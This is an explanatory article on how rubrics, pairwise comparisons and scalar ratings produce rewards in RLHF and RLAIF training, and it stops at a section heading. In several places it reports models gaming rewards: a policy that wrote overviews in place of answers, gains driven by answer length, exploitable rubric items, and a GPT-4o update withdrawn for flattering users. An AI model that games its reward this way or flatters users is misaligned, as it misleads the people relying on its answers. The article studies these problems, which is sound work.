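# Rubrics, comparisons and scalar ratings in RLHF and RLAIF: how criteria are built and how they are gamed

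## What is a preference rubric, and what does it replace?

A preference rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a language model uses to judge another language model's answers. Developers turn those judgements into a reward that steers training. The older practice, still very common, is to ask for a single verdict on the whole answer, such as a thumbs-up, a mark out of five, or a choice of the better of two answers. A rubric replaces that verdict with several smaller ones, such as whether an answer about a drug names the main side effect.

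Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational measurement and borrow three terms from that field. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric scores separate dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. They treat the holistic rubric as a forerunner because it has no separate criteria. Many of the rubrics developers use in training are atomic.

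### From an answer to an update

After pretraining, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a large base model prompted with the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the standard remedies. The model answers a prompt, somebody judges the answer, and the judgement becomes a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy.

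People can't judge every answer a training run produces, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on a limited number of human judgements. The reward model gives any answer a single score, and the policy then trains against those scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs) and trained the reward model to predict the winner of each pair. Then they trained the policy on some 31,000 further prompts without human labels, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. They also penalized the policy for drifting from its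 starting point, since optimizing too hard against a reward model can raise the score without improving the answers.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this loop but uses a language model as the judge. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the term. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, and AI judgements are the reverse. This matters for gaming because noise tends to average out over many judgements, while the policy can learn a bias that the judge repeats every time.

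### How comparisons become scores

InstructGPT's contractors produced rankings, yet the reward model gives each answer a score of its own. The step from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort; the Elo rating in chess is a rescaled version of it. It assigns each answer a score s and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

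Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training works in the opposite direction, fitting the scores to the annotators' recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 when an annotator picks A and 1.31 when one picks B. If 73 annotators out of 100 pick A, the total penalty is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 73/27, or 0.99.

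So the gap measures how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. A spelling mistake that everybody notices can produce a wide gap between two answers, while there may be no gap at all if half the annotators overlook a dangerous error. A 73% share also doesn't show whether the annotators found the answers hard to tell apart or split into two groups with different priorities. That share is realistic, since Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

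Many of the newer rubric experiments update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO does without that model and compares several answers the policy generates for the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the best answer gets an advantage of +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the middle two zero. Training then makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the judgements would provide no training signal.

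### One question, two answers

A user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is short and correct. It warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make the tablets less effective, and it advises asking a pharmacist. Answer B is longer. It gives the same warning and advice and suggests paracetamol as an alternative, but it also states a wrong dose.

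A rubric for this question might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the risk | 5 | yes | yes |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | yes | yes |
| Names an alternative painkiller | 2 | no | yes |
| States a false dose | −4 | no | yes |

Plain addition puts A ahead, 8 to 6. The simpler kinds of judgement would each leave a different record of the same two answers.

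With thumbs labels, two users who each see one of the answers would probably both click thumbs-up, because B looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the right dose. The two labels are then identical, and under GRPO two identical rewards don't favor either answer. A pharmacist who spots the error might give B a thumbs-down, but that label counts against the whole answer, including the useful sentence about paracetamol. User thumbs are still cheap and plentiful, and OpenAI used them, among other signals, to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users.

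A rating from 1 to 5 can express degrees of quality. On the sample scale that Lambert prints, a 4 means "correct, clear, and useful" and a 2 means partially correct but confusing or incomplete. B is clear, complete and wrong on one point, so it fits neither description. One annotator gives it a 3, and another, who missed the error in the dose, gives it a 5. The ratings don't record what each annotator noticed, so a developer who sees a 3 can't tell whether the answer needs a correction or a rewrite.

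Annotators can more easily say "A is better than B" than "A is a 4", and most RLHF projects collect comparisons. But each comparison records only which answer won, not why it won or whether either answer was good. Some annotation tools also ask how strong the preference is, with options running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work used eight such levels but still reduced them to a win or loss when training the reward model.

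*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade written legal answers, argues that a bare preference ranks an answer among others but gives no reasons by criterion and no grade that would still hold if the other answers changed. The review limits this objection to bare preferences, and cites a study of US exams in which pairwise judging with the rubric did as well as grading each answer separately against it.

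The rubric also leaves things out, because it covers only what its writer thought to list. B's extra length doesn't affect the score, and neither would a sneering tone or a failure to ask which tablets the user takes.

### Two separate choices

Discussions of this subject often set "rubrics" against "comparisons", as if a developer had to pick one. There are really two decisions. The judge (the model or person doing the assessing) can see one answer or two. And the judge can return one overall verdict or one verdict per criterion. Together they make four formats, shown here with the ibuprofen answers:

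| | One overall verdict | One verdict per criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One answer at a time** | Scalar rating: "B is a 3" | Pointwise rubric scoring: for B, "risk yes, referral yes, alternative yes, false dose yes" |
| **Two answers side by side** | Pairwise comparison: "A over B" | Pairwise rubric comparison: "risk tie, referral tie, alternative B, dose A" |

The columns of this table separate rubrics from scalar ratings, and the rows separate pairwise from pointwise judging. If an experiment changes both at once, we can't tell which change caused the result. For example, *Open Rubric System* (2026) tests a judge that compares two answers under a rubric against a reward model that gives each answer one score.

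Cleaner experiments exist for each choice. For the columns, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, compares plain ratings with rubrics. The researchers trained a small model with GRPO, with the judge always looking at one answer at a time, and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on a plain 1-to-10 rating, and 32.0% when the judge also had a rubric for each prompt, written without a reference answer. Some of the headline gain in this line of work comes from reference answers, though. With a plain rating from a judge that saw a reference answer but no rubric, the model scored 31.7%, and with a rubric written from the reference answer it scored 35.9%. So the rubric added about eight points without a reference and about four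 with one. HealthBench scores by rubric, which probably favours a model trained that way. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over the plain rating was at most 7%, against 31% on HealthBench, but the researchers trained on science questions for that test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied only whether the judge scored each answer alone or compared answers in pairs under each criterion, keeping the rubrics, the policy, the judge and the method of combining verdicts the same. The pairwise version averaged 63.02 over four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation, and the pointwise version averaged 57.86. The same model acted as judge in training and testing, so some of the five-point difference may reflect that judge's preferences.

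*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that pointwise scores should contain everything a comparison does, because the scores of two answers under the same rubric show which one won, while "A over B" doesn't show which criteria each answer met. This is logically right, but the winner derived from the scores may not be the one people would choose. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well judges predict which of two pieces of code people preferred. Scoring each piece alone against criteria and adding up the weighted results was right 49.6% of the time. A judge that compared the two pieces criterion by criterion was right 61.8% of the time, and a judge with no criteria came within 1.4 points of that. On this test, then, scoring each piece alone with a rubric did worse than using no rubric. The two criterion-based pipelines also produced their criteria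 by different methods, so the twelve-point gap between them isn't all due to the format.

The contrast between "rubric" and "scalar" is also misleading because every rubric used in training ends in a number. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward per answer. Gunjal and colleagues either add up weighted yes-or-no verdicts or have the judge read the whole rubric and give one mark from 1 to 10. The second method, which never produces separate verdicts, did better overall. Shen and colleagues build a table of win rates, with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion, then reduce each row to one number. Plain comparisons also become a number, through a reward model or a count of wins. The methods differ in how much the judge must consider before scoring and in whether a developer can later break the score into its parts.

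### How rubrics entered training

InstructGPT, in 2022, already had something close to a rubric. Besides ranking answers, contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no on criteria such as whether the answer made something up and whether it respected a constraint in the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues used these labels to evaluate the finished models and trained the reward model on the rankings alone. That was enough for people to prefer the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

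Later that year, Anthropic wrote part of the standard down. Bai and colleagues objected that RLHF relies on tens of thousands of labels whose combined effect nobody can summarise, so even publishing them tells outsiders little about what a model was trained to do. For harmlessness, they replaced the labels with a "constitution" of about ten principles in plain English. A model first used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A model was then shown pairs of answers with a principle and picked the better answer in each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. In the terms of the table above, this is still pairwise comparison with one overall verdict, because the principle guides the judge's choice but the judge doesn't assess each criterion separately.

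OpenAI took that further step with Rule-Based Rewards. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) thought that an instruction such as "choose the less harmful response" left the judging model too much discretion. Loose instructions had caused similar problems with human annotators. In one experiment, annotators ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to users in other countries. The researchers therefore broke the desired behaviour into small true-or-false statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" and "the reply is judgemental towards the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, whereas Sparrow, an earlier dialogue model built with similar rules, had relied on human judges. To calculate the reward, the researchers added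 a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward model's score.

The method depended heavily on the grader. The largest grader model classified 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%. With a good grader, the trained policy scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, while a policy trained on human safety feedback scored 91.7. A policy trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8, so much of the advantage over human feedback came from refusing fewer harmless requests.

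These rules covered a whole category of requests. Rubrics for individual prompts became a common source of reward in 2025, after developers had made large gains in mathematics and programming by rewarding a model only when a program could confirm the answer. They wanted something similar for medical advice or essays, which no program can check. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, argues that no single paper invented the approach, and that people who used language models as judges kept writing more detailed instructions until the instructions were rubrics. HealthBench and other tests had by then shown that prompt-specific criteria worked for evaluation.

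Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics in training. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They point out that the program-checked reward is a special case of their rubric reward, with only one criterion. They also tried using one fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt, with items like "response is concise". It did worse because a generic list leaves out what matters for a particular question, such as the ibuprofen dose.

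## How are the criteria written?

Most rubric projects write new criteria for every prompt because generic lists do worse. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that question-specific rubrics written by people picked out the better answer more reliably than coarser ones did. A professional in the field may write the criteria, or a language model may generate them from the instruction, a reference answer, or two answers that it has to tell apart.

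### Criteria from experts

Physicians produced 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 law and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. The experts wrote questions of the kind clients or colleagues ask, then a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each. A second expert edited the result, and an automated check looked for breaches of the writing rules.

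One of the legal questions concerns a client in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer from his own driveway. He faces a felony wiretapping charge because his phone also recorded sound, and his lawyer wants a pretrial strategy. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision, as the prevailing law. It earns 3 for suggesting that the lawyer take the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion. It loses points for mentioning *State v. Gerring*, which the expert marked as detrimental. Few people without legal training could have written these items, but almost anyone can check an answer against them. This is much of the appeal of expert rubrics, because once an expert has written the list, a cheaper judge can apply it thousands of times.

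To weight each criterion, the experts first placed it on one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then picked a number within that level's range, on an overall scale from +10 to −10. A separate group of experts then reviewed the criteria one by one and agreed with 93.9% of them. This is good evidence about the criteria on the lists, but reviewers who check them one by one may not notice what is missing.

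For NVIDIA's *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) banned language models from every stage of writing the criteria. Their 38 annotators produced 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, with roughly 15 to 60 criteria each, and had to justify every criterion in writing. One finance task asks for an investment memo on IFFIm, which raises money for vaccines on capital markets. One criterion for this task is that the memo says "a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact IFFIm's rating profile". Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so specialists often don't write a usable criterion at the first attempt.

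### What makes a criterion usable

Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts five rules for writing criteria. Each criterion must be correct, test only one thing, contain all the information the judge needs, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on a yes or a no. Together, the criteria must cover everything a perfect answer would include, without repeating one another.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) includes nearly the same rules, with added examples, in its prompt for a model that writes rubrics. "Response is too verbose" becomes "Response is less than 500 words long". "Names a 2010 Nobel Prize winner" becomes a list of acceptable names, because the judge may not have that information.

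Consider the criterion "The answer is clear and accurate", applied to the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. It bundles two demands, so the judge has no right verdict for an answer that is clear and wrong. Two judges can disagree about "clear", and neither can assess "accurate" without knowing the pharmacology. A better version needs several items:

| Criterion | Weight | Replaces |
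| --- | --- | --- |
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | "accurate" |
| States that ibuprofen can make blood-pressure tablets less effective | 3 | "accurate" |
| Gives a daily limit above 1,200 mg for ibuprofen bought without a prescription | −4 | "accurate" |
| Says in the first two sentences whether the user can take both | 2 | "clear" |
| Uses "NSAID" or "antihypertensive" without explaining it | −1 | "clear" |

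The third item also fixes a fault in the earlier ibuprofen rubric. A judge could apply that rubric's criterion, "States a false dose", only if it already knew the right dose. But making a criterion easier to check often makes it narrower than what its writer cared about. The new item catches one kind of dosing error and misses others, such as telling the user to take the tablets every hour. The 500-word limit has the same weakness, because 480 words of padding would pass.

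A negative item describes a fault and carries a negative weight, so a "yes" from the judge means the answer has the fault. Judges can easily get this backwards. One published grading prompt includes two worked examples of negative items, such as "Is overly verbose", which a concise answer does *not* meet.

Even the expert benchmarks break these rules. A finance rubric in PRBench gives 10 points for stating all four steps in a list and none for stating only three. In the wiretapping rubric, three criteria worth 8 points each reward nearly the same argument, that the officer had no reason to expect his words to stay private, so an answer could earn 24 points by making that argument well. One of ProfBench's sample criteria is "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use", which is no easier to check than "clear and accurate".

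There is also no agreement on how many criteria a question needs. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that experts wrote about 17 per question for PRBench, while six automatic methods averaged between 9 and 39 on the same benchmark. The right number probably depends on the judge. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate research papers, uses rubrics with hundreds of items and notes that a more reliable judge would not need rubrics divided so finely.

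### Criteria from a model

Experts need hours to write each rubric, and a training run may use tens of thousands of prompts, so some rubrics are generated automatically. The simplest method is to show a language model the instruction and ask for a checklist. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, one such checklist has two items, "Is the generated text in Spanish?" and a question about whether the translation is accurate and complete.

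In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) worried that checklists made this way merely repeat the instruction. They instead had four small models write answers of varying quality to the prompt. A larger model then reads the answers and lists all the ways an answer could fail. Each possible failure becomes a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100.

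The researchers compared the two methods by hand on 50 instructions. The version based on candidate answers scored 90 for testing one thing per item, against 68 for the direct version, and 82 against 74 for comprehensiveness. GPT-4o, which assessed 500 instructions, also preferred the candidate-based checklists overall but rated them slightly *less* comprehensive. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each kind:

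| | IFEval (average) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Direct checklists | 76.9 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| Candidate-based checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

All three benchmarks test how well a model follows detailed instructions. The candidate-based checklists did better on two of them and about the same on the third. The IFEval gap is weak evidence, since the researchers saw moderate variation between runs on that test. They also added a fixed item against off-topic material to every checklist, because early versions of the model had learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

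Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, a project of the carmaker Li Auto and three universities, wrote rubrics for about 110,000 questions in three stages:

1. A model receives the question, a reference answer and a set of rules for good criteria, and writes a first rubric. Li and colleagues include the reference answer because models that see only the question tend to drift into generic or irrelevant criteria.
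2. Several different models write rubrics in this way, and a further prompt merges them. It combines two items only if they mean exactly the same thing, and keeps the higher of the two weights.
3. A model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria that separate them. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles a particular edge case within a given running time.

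The third stage is there because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get full marks.

To measure each stage's contribution, Li and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from successively longer versions of the procedure. With rubrics written by one model without special guidance, it scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding the reference answers and rules raised the score to 63.8, merging raised it to 65.0, and the stricter criteria raised it to 66.2. On LLMEval-Med, another medical test, the score rose from 71.7 to 79.5, with half of the gain coming from the last stage.

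One rubric in the collection is for a person whose right foot turns red when it touches the floor, some time after ankle surgery. Its first criterion gives 10 points for explaining that the likely cause is gravity together with changes in circulation after the operation. Another gives 8 points for describing how blood pools in a lowered foot. A single good sentence about gravity could largely satisfy both. The cautious merging rule makes such overlap likely because it keeps a general item and a more specific version of it as separate criteria.

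Li and colleagues also tested negative criteria and found that adding them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge, which is less accurate on negative items, and they left penalties out of the final rubrics. This may be the right decision for a weak judge, but it leaves false statements unpenalized unless a positive item happens to cover them. In the original ibuprofen rubric, the short, correct answer wins only because of the penalty for a false dose. Without that penalty, the answer with the wrong dose would win by 10 to 8.

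### Criteria from pairs of answers

A reference answer shows what a good answer contains, but many worse answers contain the same things. Several projects therefore give a model two answers and ask what makes one better. *OpenRubrics* (2025) starts from pairs in which the preferred answer is already known, and keeps a rubric only if it leads to the same preference. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) doesn't need preference labels because a model generates, edits and compares the answers itself, for up to ten rounds per question. *Open Rubric System* adapts its criteria to each pair of answers it judges.

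Rezaei and colleagues moved this step into training with a method called OnlineRubrics, because a rubric written beforehand stays the same while the policy changes. They give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, and the rubric's writer could hardly have foreseen either addition.

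At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. The current policy and a second "control" model both answer the prompt. The control is either the model from before training began or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model (o3-mini) reads a pair of answers, one from each, along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with positive weights. Its instructions require it to base every criterion on something in one of the answers, and to look for answers that follow the letter of the rubric but not its spirit.
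3. After eight such comparisons, a second prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge (GPT-4.1-mini) scores the policy's answers against the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 everyday prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Every prompt had a human-written rubric. The rubric scores below are for held-out prompts and use only human-written criteria. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline's, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

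| Reward during training | Everyday rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Expert rubric score | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Plain 1-to-10 rating | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubric | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
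| Human, plus a fixed general list | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Human, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Human, plus criteria from pairs (control: starting model) | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Human, plus criteria from pairs (control: previous step) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

The largest gain over human rubrics alone is on AlpacaEval, from 46.4% to 55.0%. Much of that gain probably reflects longer answers, since it shrinks to 2.4 points when length is controlled. The held-out rubric scores rose by about two points in both domains. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 52.4% to 56.5%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed (79.9% to 80.5%).

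Rezaei and colleagues also conclude that pairs of answers are a better source of criteria than single answers. Results on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA-Diamond support this, but the two approaches have almost the same held-out rubric scores. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of pairing. The single answers all came from the starting model, so the model writing the criteria had no examples of behavior the policy learned during training. Comparing pairs with single answers from the current policy would show how much pairing adds.

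The new criteria differ a lot from the human ones. For a prompt about making a particular ring-shaped molecule from glyoxal, the human rubric gives 5 points for a valid step that forms a six-membered ring, with two suitable reactions as examples. It deducts 5 points for claiming an aldol condensation, which doesn't work here. The method's top criterion gives 5 points for a "mechanistically plausible" route that justifies each step logically and distinguishes established reactions from speculative ones. This combines several demands and doesn't specify which routes are plausible. Another new criterion gives 3 points for staying in one language throughout. A chemist would be unlikely to think of that, but it matters if the policy has started switching languages mid-answer. So the method seems most useful for catching unexpected behaviour, while human experts are still better at saying what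 a correct answer contains.

The paper has a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let g_true be the direction in which training would move the policy under the complete list, and g_rubric the direction under the actual rubric. Then

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] × (total weight of the missing criteria)

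The square-root term measures how sensitive the policy's answer probabilities are to changes in its parameters. The other term appears because a missing yes-or-no criterion can change an answer's score by at most its own weight. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the upper bound on the error, but the error itself may not shrink. The argument also assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight. It doesn't cover bad new criteria, and a model that writes eight criteria per prompt will probably write some bad ones.

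### How much does the quality of a rubric matter?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the rubric while keeping the judge the same. It used 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge. In many of them, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists into 2 to 10 yes-or-no items.

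Most judges and reward models without a rubric chose the better answer between 40% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Judges given human rubrics did better still, by a gap that Zhang and colleagues put at 27%. Their accuracy was therefore about 85% if the gap is in percentage points, or about 74% if it is a relative gain. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where length and formatting are less misleading.

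According to Zhang and colleagues, models are good at checking stated requirements but often leave unstated ones out of the rubrics they write. For example, a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents implies that the answer should avoid jargon, and a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies that it should include rest breaks. Giving the models more computation for writing rubrics brought rapidly diminishing returns.

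Model-written rubrics can also be much too strict. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares six hand-written checks with twelve generated ones on a set of correct and flawed reports. Both lists caught every flaw, but the hand-written checks passed 95.8% of the correct reports and the generated ones passed 4.2%. Presenting the checks as a list or a paragraph, or having the judge score each from 1 to 5, made almost no difference. When a report has to pass every check, wrongful rejections accumulate. If each of twelve independent checks passes 77% of correct reports, only about 4% will pass them all. Without a rubric, the judges passed every correct report but also most of those with a finding missing. In training, the reward is usually a sum, so an unreasonable criterion doesn't make a good answer fail, but it still trains the policy to satisfy that criterion.

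The quality of the criteria also strongly affects trained models. Li and colleagues trained the same base model on the questions from Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*, once with the original rubrics and once with their own. With the new rubrics, its HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Some of the gain may come from having more criteria, since their medical rubrics average more than 30 and the originals have 7 to 20.

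Rubrics can also be written automatically. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares rubrics for scientific questions head to head. Rubrics from one automated method won 70% of their comparisons, those that a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and human-written ones won 28%. People did better in RubricBench, where two annotators and a reviewer worked on every rubric and the main difficulty was noticing unstated requirements.

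### Finding the faults in a rubric

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) presents RIFT, a catalogue of nine ways rubrics fail. Three experts wrote free-form criticisms of real rubrics, and GPT-5.2 grouped these into a draft list. The experts then applied the list to more rubrics and revised it until they found no new kinds of failure. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) uses RIFT to examine medical benchmarks, and its definitions include the seven below. The examples apply them to the ibuprofen question.

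| Failure | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective | Relies on a matter of taste, with no objective anchor | "Has a reassuring tone" |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one item | "Names the risk and suggests paracetamol" |
| Ungrounded | Needs a fact check but supplies no facts | "States a false dose" |
| Missing criteria | Omits something that the prompt implies | No item on asking which tablets the user takes |
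| Hackable | Lets an answer score highly without being better | One point for every side effect mentioned |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad answers similar scores | "Mentions blood pressure" as the only item |
| Redundant | Counts the same thing twice | "Warns of raised blood pressure" and "mentions the effect on blood pressure" |

An editor can spot a subjective or non-atomic criterion by reading it. A low-signal criterion is harder to spot this way, and the reliable way to find one is to score several answers of different quality and see how much the scores vary. Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method from 2026, automates some of this work. According to Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) in *Prosa*, it splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes those that overlap or conflict, and uses answers from a deliberately weak model to flag criteria that seem to favor worse answers. They report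 that rubrics refined this way made judges more accurate on several kinds of open-ended task.

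## How do criteria become a reward, for one answer or for two?

Training needs one number for each answer, so a developer has to choose how to combine the judge's verdicts on the separate criteria. The options depend on whether the judge scores one answer or compares two.

### Scoring one answer at a time

In pointwise rubric scoring, the judge reads a single answer and gives a yes or a no for each criterion. A program then works out how much of the available weight the answer has earned. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses this formula:

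reward = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) / (total of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

The weights in the original ibuprofen rubric are 5, 3, 2 and −4, so the divisor is 14. Answer A names the risk (5), advises asking a pharmacist (3) and avoids stating a false dose (4), so it scores 12/14, or 0.86. Answer B names the risk, gives the advice and suggests another painkiller (2), but it states a false dose and so doesn't earn the last 4 points. It scores 10/14, or 0.71.

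*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another common version, which subtracts a penalty for each fault instead of giving credit for avoiding it. The program divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A then scores 8/10 and B 6/10. The gap grows from 0.14 to 0.20, but this makes no difference under GRPO, which cancels any shift or stretch applied to the whole group's scores.

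The cut-off can matter, though. An answer that contains only a wrong dose totals −4, which the program raises to 0. An empty answer also scores 0, so training doesn't favor it over the dangerous one. If avoided faults earn credit instead, the empty answer scores 4/14 and the dangerous one scores 0.

Negative criteria also make it easy to get a sign wrong. The data that Gunjal and colleagues published include two "pitfall" items, each with a weight of −1. One describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly, but the other describes good behaviour, *not* assuming that a constant for ionic compounds determines how well boric acid dissolves. A program that applied both weights as written would penalize an answer for getting the chemistry right. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by presenting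 every pitfall to the judge as something to avoid, so that a yes always counts in the answer's favour.

### Adding up verdicts, or asking for one mark

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., ICLR 2026) compared two ways of getting a reward from the same rubric. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

With "explicit aggregation", the judge checks each criterion separately and a program adds up the weights of those the answer meets. The researchers set the weights by hand according to each criterion's label: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If the four ibuprofen criteria have these labels in that order, A scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90, and B scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69.

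In "implicit aggregation", the judge reads the answer alongside the whole labelled rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This avoids having to choose numerical weights, but it also hides how much each criterion counted.

The single mark did better overall. When the judge used it with physician-written rubrics, the trained model scored 34.8% on HealthBench, close to the 35.9% it scored with model-written rubrics based on reference answers. Training the model only to imitate expert answers gave 20.4%. The researchers describe fixed weights as easier to interpret, but harder to tune and potentially brittle.

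The weights themselves may not have mattered much. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues removed parts of the rubric before training:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 37.2% |
| No importance labels | 38.8% |
| No pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The full rubric scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in the other, with what appears to be the same set-up, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. Dropping the labels or the pitfalls therefore did no visible harm, but keeping only the essential criteria probably did some. The researchers suspect that the generated pitfalls were weak because predicting a model's mistakes takes expertise.

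### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

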